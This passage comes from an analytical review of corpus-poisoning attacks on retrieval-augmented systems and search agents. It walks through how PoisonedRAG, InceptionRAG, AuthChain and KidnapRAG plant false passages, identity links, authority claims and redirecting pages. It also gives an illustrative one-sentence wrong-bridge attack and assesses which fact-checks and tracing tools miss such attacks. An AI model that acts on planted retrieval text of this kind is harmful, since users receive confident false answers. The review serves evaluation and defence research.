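The example also breaks the study's rule about preserving facts. In the original sentence, AXA lists its shares in New York and Paris. In the edited version, the shares are "reportedly also associated with" the two exchanges, which doesn't mean that AXA lists them on either. An agent that prefers Paris after reading this is responding to a change in the stated facts as well as in emphasis.

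The case may not be typical. Its chain has two hops, while every question in the benchmark has three, so it might be a simplified illustration. But Zhou and colleagues call it representative and treat the supposed error as a demonstration of the attack.

### How many errors are defensible answers?

Zhou and colleagues do not report how many such cases there are. Two people checked whether 100 of the benchmark's questions were clear and whether their reference answers were correct. After discussing their disagreements, they accepted 95% of the questions and 97% of the answers. They did not separately check whether a second answer would also be correct.

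Some of the benchmark's questions could have more than one correct answer, because several of its relations, such as a company's stock exchange, its products or the conditions a drug treats, can have more than one value. When the team listed the wrong entities on each page, they removed the reference entity, but they describe no step for removing others that also fit. Euronext Paris could therefore appear on the list of wrong entities for AXA.

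Similar faults are common in question sets built from databases. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found outdated answers, as well as questions with several valid answers of which only some were marked correct. One question in WebQSP asks who is president of Peru now, and the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a set of questions about images in which the answers came from Wikidata and the evidence from Wikipedia, and the two often disagreed. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by requiring the Wikipedia page to mention the expected entity. The AXA page passes that test because it mentions New York.

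Another dataset gives a rough idea of how often questions have more than one answer. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) built questions from Wikidata and filtered out ambiguous ones, but only 73.9% of its training questions and 85.9% of its test questions have a single answer in Wikidata. At similar rates, 14% to 26% of the 144 questions here, or about 20 to 38, would have several answers.

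Even if the attack succeeded on all of those questions and every success was a defensible answer, leaving them out would still give an ASR of 77% to 81% on the rest. The true share of ambiguous questions could be higher, because the estimates concern final answers and a question can also have more than one valid bridge. If half of the questions were ambiguous, the agent would still have gone wrong on at least 48 of the other 72, or 67%. Ambiguity alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the attack's success.

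It is a bigger problem for the comparison of roles, because an entity with the same role as the true one is the most likely to be a correct answer as well. Euronext Paris, for example, has the same role as the New York exchange. Some of the 95.8% in the same-role group may be defensible answers, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. The 68.8% for distant roles is less open to this objection.

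### Results on questions reserved for development

Zhou and colleagues say they used the other 380 questions only to develop the method and never for reported results, but an appendix reports results for all 524. Scores on questions used for tuning can be too high because the method may have been fitted to them.

Subtracting the test results from the totals shows how the reserved questions did, assuming that the totals include the same test runs:

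| Field | Test questions | Reserved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 63 of 72 (87.5%) | 133 of 162 (82.1%) |
| Medicine | 57 of 72 (79.2%) | 181 of 218 (83.0%) |
| Both | 120 of 144 (83.3%) | 314 of 380 (82.6%) |

The overall rates are almost the same, so there is no sign that tuning inflated the appendix figures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that finance questions are slightly more vulnerable because company pages mention more entities of the same type. But in the table, medicine has the slightly higher rate on the larger set of reserved questions, so the difference in the test set is probably due to chance.

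## A stand-in entity declared to be the same as the real one

The edited Pradaxa page could mislead an agent without containing a false statement about the drug. The attack in *InceptionRAG* does use false statements, but it splits them between two planted passages. The model reaches the wrong answer by combining the passages, neither of which gives that answer on its own.

The paper's example is the question of which country won the 2018 football World Cup. France won it. The attack introduces a stand-in, the winner of the football tournament at the 2016 Olympics:

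| Statement | Where it appears | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament | first planted passage | no |
| The same team won the 2016 Olympic tournament and the 2018 World Cup | second planted passage | no |
| Argentina won the 2018 World Cup | nowhere, because the model infers it | no |

In the tests, the second passage usually makes the narrower claim that the stand-in and the real entity share the property in question. For example, one question is about the number of episodes in the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*, which had 23. In one planted passage, a similar series, *Seattle Fire*, has 26 episodes in its fourth season. The other passage claims that the two series have the same number of episodes in that season, and the system answers 26.

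The linking claim can be true. Another question is about the most expensive time to visit Punta Cana, a beach resort in the Dominican Republic. The stand-in is Puerto Plata, a real resort in the same country, and prices may well peak at the same time in both. If so, any error is in the other passage, which puts the peak in early spring.

### With only one false sentence

In the football example, Argentina's Olympic win is as invented as the link. Brazil actually won the men's tournament in 2016, beating Germany in the final. Suppose that someone plants only the identity statement and leaves the rest to genuine pages:

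- The winner of the 2018 World Cup = the winner of the 2016 men's Olympic tournament (false)
- The winner of the 2016 men's Olympic tournament = Brazil (true)
- Therefore, the winner of the 2018 World Cup = Brazil (false)

This version is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how often it would work. It needs one false sentence, which doesn't mention Brazil or France but must specify the men's tournament, because Germany won the women's.

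Someone who plants a false statement that two entities are the same can't choose any wrong answer they like, because the answer depends on real facts about the stand-in. To get "Argentina" as the answer to a question about who won the 2018 World Cup, the statement could say that the 2018 World Cup is the same as the 2022 one, which Argentina won.

The original question needs only one lookup, so it has no bridge entity, and the identity statement adds a hop. A longer question, such as one asking for the capital of the country that won the 2018 World Cup, would meet the strict definition of a wrong-bridge substitution. Brazil would replace France as the bridge, and a genuine page would give Brasília instead of Paris.

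As with the *Arrival* question, a single fetch might miss the page about the Olympics, but a retrieval agent could look it up.

### Any two statements agree, but all three conflict

An identity statement works in both directions. A model that reads it alongside a genuine page about France's World Cup win could conclude that France also won the Olympic tournament, and there is no purely logical reason to favour Brazil.

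| Statements taken together | Consistent? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, and Brazil won the Olympic tournament | yes | Brazil won the World Cup |
| Same winner, and France won the World Cup | yes | France won the Olympic tournament |
| Brazil won the Olympic tournament, and France won the World Cup | yes | two different winners, as really happened |
| All three | no | at least one is false |

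Software that compares passages two at a time would therefore find no contradiction. *InceptionRAG* tested such a filter, and 71.5% to 85.5% of the attacks that had worked without it still worked, depending on the question set. But the filter did about as badly against PoisonedRAG (68.6% to 86.7%), which states the wrong answer outright and so directly contradicts genuine passages. This makes the result weak evidence that dividing the falsehood helped it evade the filter.

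In five of six tests, filters that judged each passage separately also let through more than half of the attacks that had worked without a filter.

### How often the attack worked

The experiments used HotpotQA and two sets of mostly single-hop questions, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The collections held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages. The system retrieved ten passages per question, so the two planted ones were mixed with eight others. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the chosen wrong answer.

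In the full attack, the passages also contain lines that claim authority or tell the model to treat the two entities as one. These lines read like machine commands, so the passages look more suspicious than the football example suggests. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the two plain passages alone, the full attack, and PoisonedRAG, which was also limited to two passages.

| Model | Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
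|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Two plain passages | 42.0 | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| | Full attack | 88.0 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
| | PoisonedRAG | 32.3 | 76.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Two plain passages | 44.7 | 51.3 | 33.3 |
| | Full attack | 80.3 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| | PoisonedRAG | 33.0 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning | Two plain passages | 49.0 | 61.3 | 28.0 |
| | Full attack | 83.6 | 87.6 | 81.6 |
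| | PoisonedRAG | 31.8 | 57.4 | 47.3 |

The plain passages better indicate whether models follow a false identity. They succeeded on 46% of questions on average, versus 49% for PoisonedRAG. With all three models, they did better than PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and worse on MS MARCO. Dividing a falsehood between two passages therefore didn't make it more persuasive overall than stating it directly.

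Most of the full attack's advantage came from adapting the added lines to each question. The experimenters could make up to 25 attempts per question, watching the system's answer each time, although successful attacks took only about two to four on average. When they used the same lines for every question and didn't adapt them, the average was 48%, hardly better than with no added lines. (The paper's breakdown of successes by attempt implies higher first-attempt rates, for example 43% instead of 22% for Gemini on MS MARCO, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

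### Were larger models more susceptible because they reason better?

*InceptionRAG* reports that larger models were easier to mislead. On Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with Gemini-2.0-Flash and 46.0% of the time with Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at connecting the two passages, and calls it a paradox that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable.

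This explanation is reasonable, since a model has to combine the statements to draw the false conclusion from them. But the data don't separate reasoning ability from size. Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, the only one of the three models in the table designed for extended reasoning, was less susceptible to the full attack than Gemini on all three question sets. It was only 0.6 to 3.3 points more susceptible than GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older and weaker model. With the plain passages, the three models had no consistent order.

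The sizes of these three models are uncertain too, because the companies haven't published their parameter counts. The small open models also differ from the large ones in their training and in how well they follow instructions. Since some of the added lines are in effect instructions, a large model might give the wrong answer because it follows them. The paper mentions instruction following as part of its explanation, but the tests don't isolate its effect.

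Repeated attempts may also have hidden differences between the stronger models by pushing all their rates above 80%. A fairer test would use the plain passages on one model with reasoning on and off, and on several sizes of model from the same family.

### Reading each passage alone

The team also proposes a defence called HODOR, in which the model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately and the most common answer is selected. For the World Cup question, the identity statement alone would give the model no country to name, and the Olympic passage alone would give it no link to the World Cup.

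HODOR lowered the attack's success on every question set. This fits the explanation that the model has to combine the passages, but the vote alone could also have produced the drop. Even if a model wrongly answered "Argentina" after reading the Olympic passage, that one vote would be outnumbered by the votes from several genuine passages naming France.

Older models in Jiang and Bansal's tests made that kind of mistake when they gave Delhi as a company's headquarters from a passage about a different company. Similarly, a model might answer 26 just because a passage gives that number for the fourth season of a drama about firefighters. To rule this out, the experimenters would need to run the attack with only one of the two planted passages, but all their reported tests include both.

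Isolation makes ordinary multi-hop questions harder to answer. No single page answers the *Arrival* question, so the correct answer might get no votes unless the model already knew it. The team found that accuracy on HotpotQA dropped markedly for this reason. Reading ten passages separately also takes ten calls to the model instead of one.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested a related design called MADAM-RAG, in which a separate agent reads each passage and the agents then debate. Without any attack, it answered 56.6% of questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary RAG, even though the questions needed only one lookup. It gave no definite answer in 41.4% of cases. Korn warns that differences from the original software may explain part of this weakness.

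An agent could avoid the multi-hop problem by voting separately at each hop, choosing a director from the passages about the film before searching for the birthplace. The vote would select the true director only if the passages naming that director outnumbered the planted ones. The HODOR experiments didn't test this approach.

### One passage, one document or several pages

PoisonedRAG puts the whole wrong answer in each planted passage. Korn points out that in the tests behind its 90% success rate, the system retrieved no more passages than the experimenters had planted, so the model might have had no genuine passage to read. The rates in the table above, where two of ten passages were planted, are much lower.

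AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), puts a whole false chain in one document. The document repeats each element of the question, connects them all to the wrong answer and claims that a recognized institution has confirmed that answer. One question is about the French ace pilot and adventurer who flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*. The pilot was Charles Nungesser, but the planted document names Georges Guynemer, another French ace.

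AuthChain planted one document among the five retrieved and succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions, averaged over six models. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, averaged about 60%, 45% and 56%. In these tests the model retrieves only once, so it doesn't look up the wrong person afterwards. Genuine pages about a wrong bridge can sometimes expose the error. For example, an agent that looked up Guynemer would find that he disappeared in 1917, ten years before the flight that made the aircraft famous.

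*One Shot Dominance* also tests how a plain false document fares against true ones. The experiment used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, and false documents made by changing the answer in genuine ones. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4o followed the false documents.

| Share of documents that were correct | Plain false documents | With a claim of official confirmation |
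|---|---|---|
| One half | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| Two thirds | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| Three quarters | 2.5% | 46.1% |

This suggests that the single identity statement about Brazil would often fail, because an ordinary collection has many pages that list France as the 2018 champion. The comparison isn't exact, since the altered documents directly contradicted the genuine ones.

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) spreads the false content over a series of pages that an agent finds in successive searches. In one example, the agent is asked whether the plants *Broughtonia* and *Laeliocattleya* are both orchids. The first planted page claims that *Broughtonia* is not a valid name and directs the agent to search for a person who doesn't exist. Only planted pages mention that person, so the agent finds more planted pages, and the last one tells it what to answer.

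| Attack | Where the false content sits | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | the whole answer in each planted passage | planted |
| AuthChain | a whole chain of evidence in one document | planted |
| InceptionRAG | divided between two passages | planted, as a fact about the stand-in |
| KidnapRAG | a series of pages found in successive searches | planted |
| The Brazil illustration | one identity statement | genuine |

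KidnapRAG looks most like a wrong-bridge substitution because each search depends on the one before. But its later evidence is planted too, and the last page contains an instruction rather than a fact about the wrong entity.

### Planted answers against searching agents

Choi and colleagues compared KidnapRAG with PoisonedRAG on ReAct agents and on WebThinker, a research agent for models trained to reason at length. They tested both attacks on 100 questions from each set, with the same number of planted documents per search. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the attacker's chosen text, with PoisonedRAG first and KidnapRAG second.

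| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 8 / 39 | 10 / 66 | 2 / 54 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 8 / 64 | 4 / 78 | 0 / 62 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4 / 51 | 5 / 57 | 2 / 46 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9 / 23 | 7 / 53 | 2 / 39 |

Planting answers directly never worked on more than 10% of the questions. Choi and colleagues explain that an agent can compare a suspicious page with its original question and keep searching. KidnapRAG worked more often because it steered the agent away from that question. When they merged its pages into a single document, its success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% for Qwen and from 51% to 6% for QwQ.

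The low rates for PoisonedRAG probably understate the danger of a planted fact, because neither test planted a plausible answer to a factual question, such as "Brazil". One used a harmful phrase that Choi and colleagues withhold, and the other used a database command.

The planted text also did damage that these rates don't measure. With PoisonedRAG, Qwen's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 44%, although the chosen phrase appeared in only 8% of its answers. Some agents did follow explicit instructions in planted text. One such attack on the ReAct agent running Qwen succeeded on 35% to 61% of questions, depending on the question set.

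Korn used plausible wrong answers and found much higher rates. Each of the 921 questions had one planted passage, and both systems ran on GPT-5-mini. The percentages below cover only questions where the system answered correctly without an attack and retrieved the planted passage during the attack.

| Planted passage | Ordinary RAG | Searching agent |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer plainly | 49.3% | 14.9% |
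| Also dismisses other sources as outdated | 81.9% | 43.8% |

The agent resisted better in both cases, but the second passage still misled it on more than 40% of the questions. Searching again may help on questions like these because they need only one lookup, so further searches are likely to find more pages that state the same fact correctly. An agent that has accepted a wrong bridge would search for pages about the wrong entity, and those pages might never mention the false link.

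## Genuine facts about the wrong person, and the checks that pass them

In December 2025, Google's AI Overview, a language model's summary shown above the search results, falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation saw the claim and cancelled a concert he was due to play there. The summary had blended MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same last name, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac traced the content to online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).

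Both outlets describe a mix-up between two real people, with no sign that anyone had planted a passage. The model made the error in binding, when it chose which person the articles were about. If the articles were accurate, each offence in the summary had a genuine source, but that source was about someone else.

The First Nation apologized and said MacIsaac would be welcome to perform there. Google amended its results, but The Globe and Mail found that for a time, searching for his name with a town connected to the other man still returned the false claim that he had been convicted. Global News' *Alleged defamation* reports that he sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. Its *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* reports that he had ended the lawsuit by August.

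Neither these reports nor the experiments in the earlier sections document a deliberate bridge substitution in a live system. The experimenters attacked test systems, and a real attack might not appear in a research paper. It could also be mistaken for an accident, because a successful planted link claim would look much like the MacIsaac error. An investigator would have to find the planted passage to tell them apart.

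### Biographies that mix namesakes

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, measured how often models make this kind of mistake and whether FActScore, a standard check, detects it. FActScore splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share of them that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

In one example, a Llama 2 model wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley" that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the biography scores 100%, although it describes a man who never existed.

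To see how common this was, Chiang and Lee took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 people on average. A retriever fetched five short passages per name, and five models wrote biographies from them with citations. The passages kept their page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models often had a direct clue that the passages described different people.

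The revised score, D-FActScore, checks related facts together:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, as before.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia page that best fits each group.
4. Check every fact in the group against that page only.

Under this rule, the swimmer's page can't support the coach's date of death. In another example, a biography of the explorer John Hemming gave him the schooling of one namesake and the physics degree of another. The biography's score fell from 100% to 71%.

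Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways. The last two columns are averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | Revised score | People it seems to describe | People it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama lost 16.4 points and dropped from second place to last. Its biographies nearly always read as if they were about one person. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which gave it a high FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping people apart. A model that mixes people up more often can therefore score higher when each fact is checked separately.

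Automating the revised score made it less sensitive. When GPT-3.5 did the grouping and ChatGPT did the checking, Llama lost only 8.9 points on the same biographies, just over half the gap that people found. The human figures are also uncertain, because annotators who labelled the same biographies agreed on only 74% to 85% of the individual facts.

These are old models, and even the 2023 version of ChatGPT usually told namesakes apart. The MacIsaac case shows that the error still reached the public in late 2025, though one case can't show how often this happens.

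Citation recall, the share of sentences supported by the passages they cite, has the same weakness in principle. A model that cites well could score near 100% on a biography that mixes facts about two people. Chiang and Lee could not demonstrate this because their models cited too poorly, with recall between 55% and 73%.

Each statement in the Hanley biography is true of somebody, but the *Arrival* chain contains a false one, "Christopher Nolan directed *Arrival*." FActScore would still pass that claim if the source used for checking contained the planted passage. The revised score would probably catch it, because it would check the claims about Nolan against his own page, which doesn't list *Arrival* among his films.

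That works only if the checker knows which texts are reliable pages about Nolan. On Wikipedia, each person has one page, but in a mixed collection, software might count the planted passage as another page about him. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that sorting ordinary web pages by person would take more work.

### True events in a false order

Words other than names can also connect true statements wrongly. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not cause the first. Chiang and Lee left such errors for later work.

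*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) presents a test based on the order of events. In its example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A misleading version keeps the same events but puts Amy's outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 items made from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each correct summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the previous one. The hardest versions reversed the order of 5% to 15% of the pairs of events, and the easiest reversed 80% to 90%.

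Each check had to score the correct summaries higher than the misleading ones. The table reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.

| Check | Easiest versions | Hardest versions | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, each fact separately | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, each sentence separately | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole summary at once | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
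| DoveScore, facts and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

Checking facts separately did no better than guessing. FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini to check facts, so the 14-point gap between the first and third rows comes from how the check used the model.

DoveScore is the team's own method. It separates facts about events from descriptive facts, such as a person's job, and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the events in the summary with their order in the source:

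DoveScore = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D

E is the share of event facts that are correct, D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and O measures how well the order matches, from 0 to 1. The weight α is the share of all facts that are about events. Suppose a summary has eight event facts and two descriptive facts, all true, but half of the event pairs are in the wrong order. Then α is 0.8 and O is 0.5, so the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Without O, the score would be 1.

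The gain over having the same model read the whole summary was only one point. The models were also fairly small or old by current standards, and newer ones might do better at both tasks.

DoveScore wouldn't help with *Arrival*. Nothing in the Nolan chain happens in the wrong order, so O would be 1 and the score would again depend on the separate facts. Checking claims together helps only if the check covers the relation that is wrong, which for a wrong bridge is who fills the role.

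### How splitting an answer can remove the error

Many evaluators still split answers into separate claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, checked 2,000 claims one by one against the comments the feature had retrieved. It used two verification methods because judging whether a source supports a claim is error-prone, especially when the support is spread over several passages.

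*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a more careful way to split a text into claims. After a model separates the claims, it replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations such as cause and time, and adds context that was implicit in the original. Each claim should then make sense by itself.

For a wrong bridge, the result depends on which words the model fills in. Suppose an answer reads "Christopher Nolan directed *Arrival*. He was born in the United Kingdom." The second sentence could become either of these claims:

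| Rewritten claim | True? |
|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan was born in the United Kingdom | yes |
| The director of *Arrival* was born in the United Kingdom | no |

The first version is the natural one, but it separates the fact from the question. The second keeps the role that Nolan is supposed to fill, so a checker with a reliable source could find it false. Both are grammatical, and a standard instruction to replace "he" with a name will usually produce the first version, which is true.

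The survey *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim stays true when split into atoms. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt to pick out sentences that may need more careful treatment, such as those that tie several people, dates or quantities together. Such a filter could miss the Nolan answer, because each sentence in that answer is short and simple.

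### The *Arrival* chain under each check

The system's full answer to the *Arrival* question contains three claims, each with a citation:

| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan directed *Arrival* | planted passage | yes | no |
| Nolan was born in the United Kingdom | genuine page on Nolan | yes | yes |
| London is the capital of the United Kingdom | genuine page on the country | yes | yes |

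All three claims have support, and two are true. The next table lists what common checks would find, inferred from how the checks work rather than measured.

| Check | Result for the Nolan chain | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | all three claims pass | no |
| Truth of each claim, using an outside source | two pass and one fails | yes, if someone looks at which claim failed |
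| Contradiction between passages | the three cited passages agree | only if the system also retrieved a passage naming Villeneuve |
| Answering the question again | probably "London" each time | seldom |
| Searching further on Nolan | more genuine pages about his life | only if the agent notices that *Arrival* isn't among his films |
| Reading one citation at random | one chance in three of opening the planted passage | only if the reader compares it with another source |

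The usual groundedness check tests whether the cited sources support the answer's claims. This answer passes because one of those sources contains the false statement. Testing the conclusion as a fourth claim wouldn't help, because London follows from the three passages together.

Checking claims against an outside source finds the false one, but an average score can hide it. If an answer has *n* claims and only the link claim is false, the score is (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is 67% for three claims, 90% for ten and 95% for twenty-one, which was the average number of facts in the biographies that Chiang and Lee's annotators labelled. Those biographies had average FActScores between 92% and 98%, so a long answer built on the wrong director would have a typical score. Adding true details about Nolan would raise it further.

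Repeated answering missed most of the wrong searches in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that planted text can even make answers more consistent. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer multi-hop questions ten times each, from five genuine passages or from three genuine and two planted ones. Its answers varied less with the planted passages, and it assigned those answers higher probabilities. The planted text gave the wrong answer directly, so the effect might be weaker for a wrong link early in a chain.

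Further searching fails to catch the error for a different reason. More research on Nolan will turn up interviews, biographies and birth records that confirm he was born in London. These sources are accurate and independent, but none of them is evidence about who directed *Arrival*.

A reader who opens one of the three citations at random has a two in three chance of landing on a genuine page and finding nothing wrong. Anyone who opens the planted passage will see that it supports the claim. If half the readers who opened it compared it with another source, the chance of catching the error would be 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. With ten citations instead of three, it would be 5%. Comparing sources doesn't guarantee the right conclusion, since the people in the Maple Leaf Arena study missed about three questions in ten with true and false sentences in front of them.

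### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Someone who already suspects that "London" is wrong might try to find the passage responsible. Tracing tools do this for attacks like PoisonedRAG, in which the planted text contains the wrong answer. In the Nolan chain, however, the passage that contains "London" is the genuine page on the United Kingdom.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tools. RAGForensics, an existing method, starts from a reported wrong answer and works back to the texts that led to it. TRACE, the paper's own method, needs no report. It measures how strongly each word in the retrieved passages pushes the model towards an answer, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages.

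They tested both tools on PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question and five passages retrieved. At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of the attacks on three models, and RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%. At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% and falsely flagged about 13% of clean retrievals.

Neither tool has an obvious way to find a false link planted in a single passage. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not test wrong bridges. In their reported settings, TRACE requires a phrase to recur in at least three or four passages, while the strict substitution needs only one planted passage. If several genuine pages about the film name Villeneuve, the true director, TRACE might flag him instead. Similarly, in a small test on 17 sets of clean passages, each with at least three that supported the right answer, TRACE raised an alarm in 39%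 of cases.

RAGForensics would start from "London", which the planted passage doesn't have to mention, so little would lead the tool to that passage. If it flagged the genuine page instead and an operator deleted that page, the collection would lose a correct source and keep the false claim about the link.

Ren and colleagues' D-SCAN instead monitors attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. When two of the five passages were planted, the model's attention concentrated on those two. A simple classifier trained on this pattern separated attacked from clean cases with an AUC of 83 to 93 on three sets of multi-hop questions. It worked even when the model answered correctly despite the attack.

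The questions had several hops, but the planted texts came from PoisonedRAG and supported the final answer. In the Nolan chain, the model writing "London" should be attending to the genuine page on the United Kingdom, just as an unpoisoned system would. D-SCAN might still work if it ran at every hop, because the planted passage supplies the answer to the first hop. But a model might also concentrate on a single genuine passage when only that passage names the director, so the false alarm rate would need to be tested.

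A record of every hop would make tracing easier. An investigator can follow the agent's queries backwards from London to the United Kingdom, then to Nolan, and then to the planted passage. The investigator has to check each step against an outside source instead of stopping at the first passage that contains the answer.

### What does expose a wrong bridge

The most direct way to verify the link claim is to check it against a source independent of the planted passage. For *Arrival*, the film's credits would do. A website that copied the sentence about Nolan would match the passage without adding any evidence.

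To rule out a namesake, a check has to establish that two pages describe the same person. Chiang and Lee suggest looking for explicit connections, such as a professional profile that links to a homepage, which links to the person's list of publications. A shared name isn't enough, and in the MacIsaac case only the last name matched.

A retrieved passage that names the true bridge also reveals the error, if the system detects the conflict and resolves it correctly. An agent is more likely to find such a passage if it searches for the film again after choosing a director. One extra search for each bridge entity would add two searches to the *Arrival* question, one to confirm the director and one to confirm the country of birth, and these would be far more useful than ten more searches about Nolan's life.

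The third method tests the entity against every condition in the question. If the question were about the director of both *Arrival* and *Sicario*, the planted passage would cover only one of the films, and Nolan would fail the test for the other. Someone planting text would have to falsify both links or find a wrong director who really made one of the films. The original *Arrival* question has one condition, so this method adds nothing beyond checking the link claim.

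Users' questions often include extra detail that can help identify the right person. A search for Ashley MacIsaac the Cape Breton fiddler includes a first name, a profession and a home region. The other man appears to live in Newfoundland and Labrador, so comparing those details with the articles should have raised doubts that they were about the musician. Vague conditions are less useful. Nolan is a well-known film director who was working in 2016, so checking profession and period would not rule him out.

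A reader with time to check only one claim in the Nolan answer should check the link claim, because both later lookups depend on it. It is the false claim, and a reader choosing at random would pick it only one time in three. Finding the error still requires looking beyond the passage cited for that claim.
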